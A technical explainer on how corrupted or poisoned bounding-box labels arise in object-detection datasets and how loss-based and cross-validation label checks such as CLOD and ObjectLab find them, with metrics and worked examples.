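# Automated detection of corrupted bounding boxes before detector training

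## Box labels, the ways they are corrupted, and how a label check is scored

Object detection is the computer vision task of finding the objects in an image and naming them. Driver-assistance systems, for example, use it to spot pedestrians. A detector learns from photographs in which human annotators have drawn a rectangle around each object and chosen its class from a fixed list. The rectangle and its class together make a *box*, and all the boxes in an image make up its label.

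*Natural errors* occur when annotators overlook objects, draw boxes carelessly or pick the wrong class. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had crowd workers re-annotate 5,000 images from COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. The number of boxes rose by 40 percent, mainly because the original annotators had skipped small, half-hidden or crowded objects. *Poisoned boxes* are boxes that someone has edited on purpose to change what the detector learns.

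A *label check* is any automated method that scores boxes or images by how likely their labels are to be wrong. A *flag* is a box or image whose score passes a chosen threshold. It either goes to a human reviewer or is removed from the dataset without review.

### What a detector takes in and puts out

A detector takes in an image and outputs a list of predicted boxes. Each has four coordinates, usually those of the top-left and bottom-right corners, plus a class and a confidence between 0 and 1. The given labels have the same form without the confidence, so a program can compare the two sets of boxes to find mismatches. Software usually hides predictions below a confidence cut-off. *ObjectLab* (Tkachenko, Thyagarajan and Mueller, 2023), which describes a label check, uses the common cut-off of 0.5.

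Intersection over union (IoU) measures how well two boxes agree by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. Suppose a car's correct box is 100 pixels wide and 50 high, and a predicted box of the same size sits 20 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 4,000 pixels and together cover 6,000, so their IoU is 0.67. If the predicted box were 50 pixels too far to the right, the IoU would be 0.33. *ODPure* (Zeng, Duan and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual rule that a detection is correct if the classes match and the IoU reaches a set threshold, often 0.5. At that threshold, only the first prediction would overlap the correct box enough to pass.

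Detectors consider far more candidate boxes than there are objects (around 20,000 per image in one popular design), and many of them cover the same object. Non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates. It keeps the most confident box, discards every other box that overlaps it beyond a set IoU, and repeats with the most confident remaining box. When two people stand close together, this can discard the prediction for one of them, leaving a label check with nothing to compare against that person's labeled box.

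The standard metric for a detector is mean average precision (mAP), which is the average over all classes of the area under each class's curve. The curve plots the share of predictions that are correct against the share of true objects found as the confidence threshold falls.

### Four ways to corrupt a street scene

A photograph of a crossing might have four correct boxes, one each for a pedestrian on the stripes, a cyclist behind the pedestrian, a parked car and a traffic light.

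- **Deleted box.** The pedestrian's box disappears. A detector that trains on the image now learns to treat that person as background.
- **Inserted box.** A "person" box appears on empty asphalt.
- **Relabeled box.** The rectangle around the parked car stays put, but its class changes to "bus".
- **Shifted box.** The cyclist's box keeps its class and slides sideways until it covers the back wheel and a stretch of curb.

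Schubert, Kahl and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection*, call these drops, spawns, flips and shifts. They added all four at random to well-labeled data to test whether a label check could find them. Errors added deliberately for such a test are called *injected errors*. They altered a fifth of the boxes, split equally among the four corruptions. To shift a box, they redrew it until its IoU with the original was between 0.4 and 0.7. To spawn a box, they copied one from another image and kept its coordinates, so that a spurious car would appear on the road and not in the sky.

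Deletions are the hardest to find because, unlike the other three corruptions, they leave no box to inspect. As Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, finding one requires reviewing the whole image. The border between a shift and a deletion is a matter of convention. In their study of pedestrians, an object counts as missing if no box overlaps it, and as misaligned if its best overlapping box has an IoU below 0.5.

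Tkachenko and colleagues found no superfluous boxes in the datasets they examined, and their score does not penalize an annotated box merely because no prediction matches it. Schubert and colleagues did find some in KITTI, a dataset of driving scenes. Many of these were boxes kept on objects that had passed out of sight, for example behind a bus. A check designed around honest annotators' mistakes may therefore do little to detect a box that an attacker has inserted where there is no object.

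### Who can change the labels, and what for

The simplest case is an attack by a labeling contractor. *CIS-BA* (Zhao, Lang and colleagues, 2025) assumes a company that outsources only the annotation work and audits what comes back. The attacker can edit labels but cannot alter or add images or interfere with training. A contributor to public data can change images as well as labels. *BadDet* (Chan, Dong and colleagues, 2022) considers an attacker who modifies both in a small portion of a clean dataset and releases the result on the internet.

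Anyone with write access to the stored files can also corrupt the labels. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in the US and abroad, tells organizations to protect data against insiders and network intruders from the moment it arrives. It also warns that third-party data may be inaccurate by accident or through malice, though a wrong box looks the same in either case.

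Many attacks plant a *backdoor*, a hidden behavior that appears only when an image contains a *trigger*, some pattern or object. The choice of trigger depends on what the attacker can edit. An attacker who can edit images can paste in a trigger and change the boxes around it, but one who can edit only labels has to pick a trigger that the photographs already contain, such as a person holding an umbrella overhead in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) had already shown that changing labels alone can plant a backdoor in an image classifier, which names a whole image without locating anything in it.

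Attackers can also poison training data without changing the labels. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls poisoning "clean-label" when the attacker has no control over the labels. *Attacking by Aligning* (2023) applies the idea to detectors by modifying only the training images. The boxes stay as the annotators drew them, so there is no corrupted box for a label check to detect.

Deleting boxes teaches a detector to miss objects, inserting them teaches it to detect objects that aren't there, and relabeling them teaches it to predict the wrong class. To build their backdoors, Chan and colleagues remove the target class's boxes from images with the trigger, add a box centered on the trigger, or keep a box's coordinates and change its class. They give the example of a self-driving car that brakes because it detects a nonexistent person on a highway. This literature covers shifted boxes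 less often, although *AutoDetect* (2025), a study of poisoning in military applications, notes that an attacker can target a detector's localization as well as its classification.

An attacker may also simply want a worse detector, and can then corrupt boxes without any trigger. A backdoor is harder to notice because its designer wants the detector to score about as well as a clean one on ordinary test images, so a good mAP is no evidence that the boxes were uncorrupted. The *poison rate* is the share of training images (or of boxes, where stated) that the attacker has altered, and it can be small. An *adaptive attacker* knows which label check the defender will run and chooses the poison accordingly.

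### What "before training" means

Most label checks first train an *auditing detector* on the suspect dataset. They then look for boxes that disagree with its predictions or produce a high loss, the number that training tries to reduce. After the review, the owner trains the *final detector*, which goes into use. "Before training" means before the final detector is trained, and the check protects only that detector. The auditing detector has already learned from the wrong boxes and may have acquired a backdoor from them, so it should not go into use.

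A detector trained on corrupted boxes can still catch the errors, because random errors do not form a consistent pattern for it to learn. When Schubert and colleagues altered a fifth of the training boxes in BDD100k, another driving dataset, their detectors lost at most 3.9 points of mAP. The same reasoning does not apply to poisoned boxes that all follow one rule, since a detector can learn the rule.

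To guard against memorization, Tkachenko and colleagues split the dataset into five parts, train a copy of the detector on four of them, and use it to predict the boxes in the fifth. They do this once for each part, which takes five training runs and gives every image a *held-out prediction*, meaning one from a copy that never trained on that image. This stops a copy from repeating a wrong box it memorized from the image being checked, but it can still learn an error that recurs throughout the dataset, because the same error appears in the four parts it trains on.

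A few checks use a pretrained model instead of training one on the suspect data. In their 2026 benchmark, Penquitt and colleagues ran most of the checks on predictions from Grounding DINO, a detector that can look for classes given as text. Such a model has learned nothing from the suspect boxes unless its training data included the same public dataset.

### How to score a label check

To grade a check, researchers need data in which they know the wrong boxes. Each box then falls into one of four groups: wrong and flagged (a true positive, TP), correct but flagged (a false positive, FP), wrong but missed (a false negative, FN), or correct and left alone (a true negative, TN). Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, set out the usual formulas:

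- **Precision** is TP / (TP + FP), the share of flags that are really wrong.
- **Recall** is TP / (TP + FN), the share of wrong boxes that the check flags.
- **False positive rate** is FP / (FP + TN), the share of correct boxes that it flags by mistake.
- **F1** is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Papers often report it at whichever threshold makes it highest.

Precision and recall need to be read together. Penquitt and colleagues (2026) tried the crude method of reviewing every prediction that matched no given box. On Pascal VOC, an older photograph collection, this method had 100 percent recall but only 0.39 percent precision, so a reviewer would have to check roughly 250 candidates for each real error.

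All four measures depend on the threshold, whereas AUROC covers every possible threshold. It is the area under the curve of recall against the false positive rate, and it equals the chance that the check ranks a random wrong label as more suspicious than a random correct one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. *Average precision*, the area under the curve of precision against recall, also covers every threshold, but guessing gives a score equal to the share of labels that are wrong.

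AUROC can flatter a check when errors are rare. Suppose that a check flags 90 percent of wrong boxes and 5 percent of correct ones, and that it gives only two scores, "suspicious" and "fine". Run it on two datasets of 10,000 boxes:

| | 100 boxes wrong | 5,000 boxes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| True flags | 90 | 4,500 |
| False flags | 495 | 250 |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 5% |
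| AUROC | 0.925 | 0.925 |
| Precision | 15% | 95% |
| F1 | 26% | 92% |

The check is equally good at telling wrong boxes from correct ones in both columns, and AUROC measures only that ability. In the left column there are 99 correct boxes for every wrong one, and the check wrongly flags 5 percent of the correct boxes, so about five flags in six are false. A lower poison rate would raise the proportion of false flags further.

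With one of their detectors, trained on the corrupted version of BDD100k, Schubert and colleagues' check reached an AUROC of 0.93, but its best F1 was 28 percent. No threshold gave both precision and recall above 28 percent. A fifth of the labeled boxes were wrong, but errors were rarer among the candidates because most of the methods they compared also scored predicted boxes. One such test had more than 80,000 candidates for 17,064 labeled boxes, and most of the candidates were not label errors.

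Studies also differ in how they count a find. Schubert and colleagues count a corrupted box as found when the check's candidate overlaps it with an IoU of at least 0.3. Penquitt and colleagues (2026) require only 0.1, reasoning that a rough location is enough for a human reviewer. ObjectLab ranks whole images, so an image with five bad boxes counts once. These differences alone make scores from different papers hard to compare.

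*Precision among the top 100 flags* is the share of the 100 most suspicious items that are really wrong. It may matter most to someone who has only an afternoon for review, and it is practical for natural errors because it can be calculated without knowing every error in the dataset. Tkachenko and colleagues ranked COCO's 118,000 training images with ObjectLab, checked the top 100 by hand, and found 71 mislabeled. When they ranked the images by the detector's mAP on each, they found 22. A dataset with only 40 bad images cannot score above 40 percent on this measure. The measure also leaves recall unknown, because it doesn't count the mislabeled images further down the list.

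## Inspecting the training loss of each box

Random errors follow no pattern that a detector can learn, so the loss on a corrupted box tends to stay high after the losses on correct boxes have fallen. Schubert and colleagues built a label check on this difference that computes a separate loss for every candidate box in an image and lists the boxes with the highest losses first for review.

The auditing detector works in two stages. The *proposal stage* finds regions that may contain an object and gives each an *objectness* score from 0 to 1. The *classification stage* adjusts the edges of each region and assigns the region a probability for every class. Both stages have a classification loss and a regression loss.

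The classification loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the detector gave to the labeled class. The loss is 0.11 when that probability is 0.9, and 3.5 when it is 0.03. The regression loss compares the coordinates of the predicted and labeled boxes. It grows with the square of small differences and linearly with large ones.

### How the check scores a box

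The check starts from a trained detector and leaves its parameters fixed.

1. The proposal stage produces candidate boxes for the image. The check computes each candidate's classification and regression loss against the given boxes, exactly as in training.
2. The check adds the given boxes themselves as extra candidates. Without this step, a box inserted on empty road might have no candidate near it and would escape inspection.
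3. It drops candidates with an objectness below 0.25 and removes duplicates by non-maximum suppression, but keeps the box with the highest loss instead of the most confident one.
4. The classification stage refines and classifies the remaining candidates, and the check computes the same two kinds of loss again.
5. The sum of all four losses is the candidate's score. After another round of removing duplicates by loss, the check ranks what is left.

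There is no cut-off on the detector's confidence at the end, because even a cut-off of 0.0001 would remove most of the candidates that reveal inserted boxes.

### Which part of the loss rises

Each of the four corruptions from the street scene raises a different part of the sum:

| Corruption | What the detector predicts | Loss that rises |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian's box deleted | High objectness where the labels show background | Classification loss in the proposal stage |
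| "Person" box inserted on asphalt | Objectness near zero, then no clear class | Classification loss in both stages |
| Parked car relabeled "bus" | A high probability for "car" | Classification loss in the classification stage |
| Cyclist's box shifted | A rectangle around the whole cyclist | Regression loss in both stages |

If the detector gives the pedestrian an objectness of 0.95, the loss is 0.05 with the box in place and 3.0 with the box deleted. For the inserted "person" box, an objectness of 0.02 gives a loss of 3.9, and spreading probability evenly over ten classes adds 2.3. Relabeling the car doesn't increase the loss in the proposal stage, because that stage only separates objects from background.

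A correct box can produce the same pattern as an inserted one. If the detector fails to recognize a small or half-hidden object, it predicts background there, and the object's correct box gets a very high loss. Schubert and colleagues found this on COCO and Pascal VOC, where many of the boxes at the top of the list were of this kind. A high loss therefore means that the detector's prediction differs from the label, and either may be wrong.

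### A proof for relabeled boxes

Schubert and colleagues also prove, in their Proposition 1, that cross-entropy separates correct class labels from wrong ones under certain conditions. The proof concerns classification alone. It covers relabeled boxes and leaves out the regression losses that should reveal shifted ones. It makes three assumptions:

- Every input has the same probability *p* of carrying a wrong class.
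- A wrong class is equally likely to be any of the other *C* − 1 classes, where *C* is the number of classes.
- The model can learn the distribution of labels, errors included. Given enough training data, its predicted probabilities come close to the true label frequencies. The gap between the two, measured by a quantity called Kullback-Leibler divergence, averages less than a small number ε over all inputs.

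The last condition may itself fail with a small probability δ, if the training sample happens to be unrepresentative. The proposition then introduces a tolerance κ (kappa), the largest error allowed in any predicted probability. If *p* is smaller than (1 − 2κ)(*C* − 1)/*C*, two bounds hold for at least a share 1 − 2ε/κ² of inputs:

- A correct label has a loss below −ln(1 − *p* − κ).
- A wrong label has a loss above −ln(κ + *p*/(*C* − 1)).

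With 10 classes and a flip rate of 0.2, a model that had learned the label frequencies perfectly would give the correct class a probability of 0.8 and each wrong class 0.2/9, or 0.022. If each probability is off by less than κ = 0.1, the correct class still gets more than 0.7, so its loss is below 0.36. A wrong class gets less than 0.122, so its loss is above 2.10. Any threshold between 0.36 and 2.10 separates the two groups. The condition on *p* allows flip rates below 0.72 in this example. At 0.72, both bounds correspond to a probability of 0.18 and the gap closes.

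The proof uses Markov's inequality to limit how many inputs can have a large divergence when the average is small, and Pinsker's inequality to show that a small divergence means a small difference in probabilities. With κ at 0.1, the guarantee covers 95 percent of inputs only if ε is at most 0.00025, and a detector working on crowded streets is unlikely to reach an ε that small. The proposition explains why losses can separate wrong labels from correct ones, but it doesn't predict how well they will do this on a given dataset.

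The proof also depends on its assumptions about flips. If annotators had labeled 60 percent of all vans "car", a well-trained model would predict "car" for vans, and the correct labels would have the higher loss. Poisoning tied to a trigger can invalidate the proof in the same way, by concentrating one wrong class on the images with the trigger.

### Results on injected errors

Schubert and colleagues wanted benchmark data with very few existing errors. They used 12,454 training and 882 test images from BDD100k, all taken by day in clear weather, and 20,000 training and 2,000 test images from EMNIST-Det, a set of handwritten letters pasted into COCO photographs. They corrupted a fifth of the test boxes and trained each detector twice, once on the original training labels and once on training labels corrupted in the same way.

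They compared the loss with three other scores. *Detection score* is the detector's confidence in a candidate. *Entropy* measures how evenly the detector spreads its probability over the classes. Hu and colleagues had proposed the third score, the *probability differential*, for aerial images. For each prediction that overlaps the given box, it subtracts the probability of the given class from the highest probability among the other classes, adds 1 and divides by 2. The box's score is the average over those predictions. If a prediction for a car relabeled "bus" gives 0.9 for "car" and 0.03 for "bus", the differential is (1 + 0.9 − 0.03)/2, or about 0.94. Under the correct label it would be about 0.07.

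These are the results with Swin-T, the smaller of the two networks they tried. Each cell gives the AUROC and then the best F1:

| Test data and training labels | Loss | Detection score | Entropy | Probability differential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST-Det, original | 0.995 / 95.5% | 0.732 / 64.7% | 0.715 / 49.6% | 0.597 / 62.3% |
| EMNIST-Det, corrupted | 0.994 / 93.4% | 0.824 / 62.4% | 0.773 / 45.3% | 0.623 / 62.2% |
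| BDD100k, original | 0.963 / 56.6% | 0.768 / 31.1% | 0.717 / 22.2% | 0.606 / 52.7% |
| BDD100k, corrupted | 0.922 / 36.0% | 0.892 / 31.7% | 0.694 / 18.3% | 0.576 / 34.7% |

The loss comes first in every row, but its lead depends on the metric. On BDD100k, the probability differential looks poor by AUROC but comes within four points of the loss by F1. It scores only given boxes, so it misses every deletion, which lowers its AUROC. It also ranks far fewer candidates than the other methods, so it has fewer chances to raise false flags.

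Results also vary by type of corruption. For the loss check on BDD100k, again with Swin-T:

| Corruption | AUROC, original training labels | AUROC, corrupted | Best F1, original | Best F1, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.949 | 0.917 | 41.8% | 37.9% |
| Inserted | 0.985 | 0.906 | 75.0% | 18.0% |
| Relabeled | 0.997 | 0.996 | 74.5% | 60.3% |
| Shifted | 0.655 | 0.572 | 16.8% | 12.7% |

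Schubert and colleagues conclude that, of the methods, only the loss detects all four corruptions efficiently. This holds on EMNIST-Det, where the AUROC for shifted boxes is above 0.99, but on BDD100k the loss detects shifted boxes little better than guessing. This is probably because the detector is much weaker on BDD100k, with a mAP of 52 against 98 on EMNIST-Det. If its predicted boxes are often loose, correct annotations will have high regression losses too.

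*Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (Penquitt, Riedlinger and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with the original study, later reported less favorable results for the loss check. On Pascal VOC and COCO with injected deletions, insertions and relabelings, the check reached an F1 of 22.5 percent on VOC and 25.8 percent on COCO. A simpler baseline, which flags confident predictions that have no matching box of the same class, reached 43.8 and 51.4 percent. On VOC the loss check found 720 of 2,966 errors and raised 2,707 false flags.

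Scoring may partly explain the difference from the original results, since Penquitt, Riedlinger and colleagues used a fixed threshold and the original study chose the best one. But the simple baseline also had higher average precision on VOC, which covers all thresholds, at 24.2 percent to 1.4 percent. The many hard but correct boxes in everyday photographs are another plausible cause. Penquitt and colleagues (2026) also found that checks that work well on synthetic noise perform poorly on real label errors.

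### What training on corrupted labels costs

Someone who suspects a dataset usually has no clean version to train the auditing detector on, so the "corrupted" results are more realistic. On BDD100k with Swin-T, corrupting the training labels lowered the AUROC of the loss check only from 0.963 to 0.922, but it lowered the best F1 from 56.6 to 36.0 percent.

Most of that damage came from the first few errors. The best F1 fell to 43.4 percent with 5 percent of training boxes corrupted, and to 39.4 percent with 10 percent corrupted. The detector's mAP barely changed, from 52.1 with the original labels to between 50.2 and 50.4 at all three levels of corruption. An owner who looked only at mAP would not notice that the check had become much less precise.

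Inserted boxes show the steepest fall, from 75.0 to 18.0 percent. These boxes are placed where objects of the labelled class are common, so a detector that trains on them probably learns that an ordinary patch of road is sometimes labelled "car", and later boxes of this kind then produce a lower loss.

A larger network did worse. ResNeSt101, with about 95 million trainable parameters to Swin-T's 72 million, dropped from 54.6 to 27.9 percent overall and from 60.4 to 7.4 percent on inserted boxes. More training data didn't help either. On corrupted labels, a Swin-T detector trained on 1,556 images had a mAP of 40.7, almost ten points below the one trained on all 12,454. Yet the loss check with the smaller training set had the better F1, at 44.5 percent against 36.0, so the best detector is not always the best one for auditing labels. Schubert and colleagues suggest overfitting as a possible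 explanation, although more data usually reduces overfitting.

All these scores are for test images that the auditing detector never trained on. Finding corrupted boxes is harder for an owner who trains a detector on a suspect dataset and then inspects the losses on the same images, because the detector has already trained on the boxes being checked.

### Memorization

A network with tens of millions of parameters can fit individual labels even when they follow no general pattern. Early in training, a detector might give the relabeled car a probability of 0.03 of being a bus, for a loss of 3.5. After it has trained on that image many times, the probability may have climbed to 0.95 and the loss fallen to 0.05. Correct boxes have a similar loss, so the loss no longer identifies the wrong label.

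The network fits wrong labels late in training because the correct labels dominate at first, since they are more numerous and push the parameters in a consistent direction. Once the network fits the correct labels, their losses are small and most of the remaining loss comes from the wrong labels, so further training reduces the loss on those. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) calls the two periods early learning and memorization, and proves that they occur even in simple linear models.

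*Using Early-Learning Regularization to Classify Real-World Noisy Data* (2021) describes an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labeled images, with 20 percent of the labels made wrong. By the 50th epoch, or pass through the training data, the classifier had memorized almost all of the wrong labels. Its final losses would then be useless for checking those images. Memorization also violates the learnability assumption behind Proposition 1, under which the model gives a wrong class a probability near its overall frequency of 0.022, whatever the image's label.

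Detectors go through the same two periods, but the timing depends on the kind of error. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *ELDET* that the pattern appears earlier for wrong positions than for wrong classes. A single stopping point could therefore suit boxes with wrong classes but come too late for boxes with wrong positions.

Even without clean labels, a dataset's owner can estimate when early learning ends. *Dynamic Loss Decay based Robust Oriented Object Detection on Remote Sensing Images* (2024) tracked a detector for aerial images as it trained on boxes with wrong classes. The detector's mAP against the clean labels rose quickly for 12 epochs and slowly after that. Its accuracy against the corrupted labels, which any owner can compute, followed a similar curve.

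### Losses from earlier in training

Held-out predictions avoid the problem of memorization, but they require several training runs. Recording losses early, before the network has memorized much, takes less compute. *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (2021) scored images in a classification dataset by the size of the network's error early in training. Images with corrupted labels tended to score higher, and an image's score tended to rise when its label was corrupted.

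Averaging each box's loss over all of training avoids having to choose the right epoch. In *Loss Knows Best*, Alwis, Chandra and colleagues (2026) saved a copy of their model after each of 200 epochs and averaged each video frame's loss across all the copies. On surgical videos with stretches of mislabeled frames, the average loss had an AUROC of 0.920, compared with 0.818 for the loss from the final copy alone. Corrupting 20 percent of the training videos lowered the average's AUROC only to 0.904.

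Those figures are for whole frames from videos the model had not trained on, so they don't show how well averaging works on boxes that a detector has memorized. The method also requires storing every copy of the model and running all of them on every frame. Alwis and colleagues caution that rare events and ambiguous images can have high average losses too.

Kim, Munsif and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Labeling Driven Refinement of Benchmark Object Detection Datasets*, applied the idea to a detector and to natural errors. They trained Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector, on COCO. For every image, they tracked the same four kinds of loss that the box-level check adds up, along with their gradients, which indicate how strongly each loss affects the parameter updates. They then trained a small network called an autoencoder to compress and reconstruct these eight numbers. Most images follow a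 common pattern that the autoencoder can reproduce, so a large reconstruction error marks an unusual image.

Kim and colleagues also had to correct two flaws in the ordinary regression loss. It leaves out predictions that match no given box, although an unmatched prediction is the main sign of a deleted box, so they scaled the loss up with the number of unmatched predictions. It also falls to zero when the detector finds nothing in an image that has boxes, so they replaced that zero with the highest loss recorded so far. These changes raised the AUROC from 0.800 to 0.844. It rose to 0.857 when they gave losses more weight than gradients, and the proposal stage's regression loss less weight than the other three losses.

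The best F1 was 71.5 percent. A human expert had marked about 35 percent of the 117,000 images as containing at least one error, so an image picked at random would have had an error about a third of the time. The check flagged the top 35 percent of images to match the expert's share, which a dataset owner would not normally know in advance. It flags whole images, so a reviewer still has to find the wrong box.

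Another approach is to change the loss function so that the network is less likely to fit wrong labels. *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) reports that standard losses such as cross-entropy weaken label-error detection because models fit the errors, and that two modified losses improved detection in nearly all experiments. The work was on classification, so a detector would also need a similarly modified loss for box coordinates.

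Some methods use the loss to discard suspect boxes while the final detector trains, rather than before. In *co-teaching*, two networks start from different random parameters and each selects low-loss examples for the other to train on, so that neither simply reinforces its own mistakes. *Training Object Detectors With Noisy Data* (2019) adapted co-teaching to object detection.

In *Robust Object Detection with Pseudo Labels from VLMs using Per-Object Co-teaching*, Bhaskar, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) used the training loss of each box to filter boxes drawn by a vision-language model. They gradually raised the share of discarded boxes from zero to 20 percent. On KITTI, this raised the detector's mAP from 31.1 to 46.6, while discarding whole images by their loss gave 39.4. Training on human labels gave 90.3, so filtering boxes closed only about a quarter of the gap.

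In experiments by Bhaskar and colleagues, selecting boxes by the sum of regression and class loss gave an mAP of 46.6, and adding the objectness loss lowered it to 43.8. They found objectness too sensitive to the background to be a reliable guide. This is a problem for finding deleted boxes, because the check by Schubert and colleagues relies on objectness to detect them. Co-teaching of this kind doesn't face the problem because it only filters existing boxes and can't restore missing ones.

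Early losses can also miss errors, because networks learn some wrong labels almost as quickly as correct ones. Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Sample Selection Against Label Noise by Cutting Mislabeled Easy Examples*, studied such cases in classification and found them particularly harmful to the trained model. In a street dataset, a van labeled "car" could be one of them. It looks enough like a car for the loss to be low from the start, so neither stopping early nor averaging the loss over epochs would flag it for review.

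## Comparing labels with held-out predictions: CLOD and ObjectLab

A detector that has trained on the van labeled "car" may repeat that label with high confidence. A copy trained without the image can't have memorized its label, and will probably predict "van" if most other vans in the dataset have the right class. CLOD and ObjectLab look for such disagreements between the given boxes and predictions on held-out images. They need only the detector's predicted boxes, classes and confidences, not its losses, so they work with any detector.

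### Cross-validation

Tkachenko and colleagues get held-out predictions from five-fold cross-validation, training each copy of the detector on four parts of the dataset and using it on the fifth. *Making Binary Classification from Multiple Unlabeled Datasets Almost Free of Supervision* (2023) notes that the original work on confident learning, the method behind CLOD, used four-fold cross-validation because predictions for images in the training data would be over-confident. Using five parts is a compromise between the amount of training data for each copy and the number of training runs. Each copy trains on 75 percent of the data with four parts, 80 percent with five and 90 percent with ten, but ten parts take ten training runs. A copy with less training data makes more mistakes, and each mistake can cause a correct box to be flagged.

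A random split can fail on video because neighboring frames are nearly identical and a wrong box may persist through many of them. If one frame is in part 1 and the next is in part 2, the copy used to check the first frame has trained on almost the same picture with the same wrong box. Keeping all the frames of a recording in one part avoids this. Thinning out the frames also helps. When Tkachenko and colleagues built a test set from synthetic driving videos, they kept at least 28 frames between any two images.

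One training run is enough to check part of a dataset. *Finding Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets*, a tutorial from Cleanlab, where ObjectLab's authors worked, trains a detector on one set of images and audits the labels of a separate validation set. Checking every image requires the full cross-validation, which still fails against a trigger that appears in all five parts.

### Confident learning in classification

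CLOD adapts a method for finding mislabeled images in classification datasets. The method, described in *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019), uses the given labels and the held-out probabilities that a model assigns to each class. An image's *self-confidence* is the probability the model assigns to its given label. For example, if the model gives an image labeled "car" a 0.35 probability of being a car, the image's self-confidence is 0.35. A low value suggests that the label is wrong.

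A model may be more confident about some classes than others, so a single threshold would treat the classes unequally. Northcutt and colleagues give each class its own threshold, which is the average probability the model assigns to that class across all images with that label. Suppose the average is 0.9 for "car" and 0.6 for "van". An image labeled "car" with a probability of 0.65 for "van" exceeds the van threshold, so the method counts it as a mislabeled van. An image labeled "van" with a probability of 0.65 for "car" is not counted as an error, because 0.65 is below the car threshold. Choosing the most probable class would have marked both labels as wrong.

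The method arranges the counts in a table of given classes against estimated true classes and uses it to estimate how often annotators confuse each pair. Northcutt and colleagues estimated that 645 images of missiles in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, were labeled "projectile", a broader class.

The method assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends on the true class alone. A leopard is more likely to be labeled "jaguar" than "bathtub", but every leopard has the same chance of each wrong label. This is a reasonable approximation for tired or hurried annotators, but not for an attacker who relabels only the cars next to a particular object.

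### How CLOD turns boxes into rows

Confident learning needs a list of examples, each with a label and a set of class probabilities. A classification dataset is already such a list, but an image in a detection dataset has several boxes, and the detector may predict more or fewer boxes than the annotators drew. *Combating noisy labels in object detection datasets* (Chachuła, Łyskawa and colleagues, 2022) introduces CLOD (Confident Learning for Object Detection), which solves this by grouping boxes that seem to refer to the same object.

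1. CLOD collects all the given and predicted boxes in an image and measures the distance between any two as 1 minus their IoU. Identical boxes have a distance of 0, and boxes that don't overlap have a distance of 1.
2. It merges boxes into clusters. Two clusters merge if any box in one is close enough to any box in the other, a rule known as *single linkage*. The default limit is an IoU of 0.5.
3. Each cluster gets a row of labels with one column per class and an extra column for background. A class column is 1 if the cluster has a given box of that class, and 0 otherwise. The background column is 1 only if the cluster has no given box at all.
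4. Each cluster also gets a row of probabilities. A class column holds the highest confidence among the cluster's predictions of that class, or 0 if there are none. The background column is 1 if the cluster has no predictions, and 0 otherwise.
5. CLOD compares the two rows column by column and combines the results into one score between 0 and 1. A low score means that the label is suspect.

The background column lets CLOD cover deleted and inserted boxes. A deleted box leaves a prediction where the labels have background, and an inserted box leaves a label where the detector predicts background.

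In step 5, the self-confidence of a column is *p* if the label is 1 and 1 − *p* if the label is 0, where *p* is the column's entry in the probability row. It is high when the detector's probability is close to the label. CLOD sorts these values from highest to lowest and computes a running average. The average starts at the highest value, and each later step sets it to α times the next value plus (1 − α) times the old average.

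The formula comes from *Identifying Incorrect Annotations in Multi-Label Classification Data* (2022), which deals with images that can have several labels. It proposes an α of 0.8, which gives the lowest values the most influence because they come last. The higher values still count a little, so an example with several doubtful labels scores lower than an example with one.

### A worked example with three classes

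Suppose the classes are person, car and bus. The table shows the self-confidence in each column for five clusters and the resulting score when α is 0.8.

| Cluster | Person | Car | Bus | Background | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct "car" box, predicted at 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.92 |
| "Person" box inserted on asphalt, no prediction | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Pedestrian's box deleted, person predicted at 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.056 |
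| Pedestrian's box deleted, person predicted at 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.152 |
| Car relabeled "bus", car predicted at 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.056 |

For the correct car, the sorted values are 1, 1, 1 and 0.9. The average stays at 1 for three steps and then becomes 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.92.

For the inserted box, the label row shows a person where the probability row shows background, so the rows differ in two columns. The sorted values are 1, 1, 0 and 0. The average falls from 1 to 0.2 at the third step and to 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 at the fourth.

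The deleted box at a confidence of 0.9 has the values 1, 1, 0.1 and 0. The third step gives 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.28 and the fourth gives 0.2 × 0.28 = 0.056. Adding classes with no labels or predictions would not change any of these scores, because each one adds another 1 at the front of the list, where the average is already 1.

### Deletions and the detector's own mistakes

The score for a deleted box depends on one unreliable number, the confidence of a prediction that no label supports. When a cluster contains no given box, the background column has a label of 1 and a probability of 0, so its self-confidence is 0. This value comes last in the sorted list, and the final step multiplies the average by 0.2. Every unmatched prediction therefore scores below 0.2, however unsure the detector was.

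A cluster with one predicted class at confidence *p* scores 0.2 − 0.16*p*, while a correct box that the detector finds with the same confidence scores 0.2 + 0.8*p*. Even a stray prediction at confidence 0.05 scores 0.192 and looks more suspicious than a correct box detected at 0.3, which scores 0.44.

This does harm because detectors often predict objects that aren't there. Suppose a detector mistakes a poster for a pedestrian at a confidence of 0.9. The cluster scores 0.056, the same as a real pedestrian whose box someone deleted, and nothing else in the two rows distinguishes them. Weak predictions are far more common than confident mistakes like this one. In one of their runs on COCO, Chachuła and colleagues had 3.94 million predictions for about 886,000 given boxes. Even if every given box had shared its cluster with two predictions, more than two million would have been left over.

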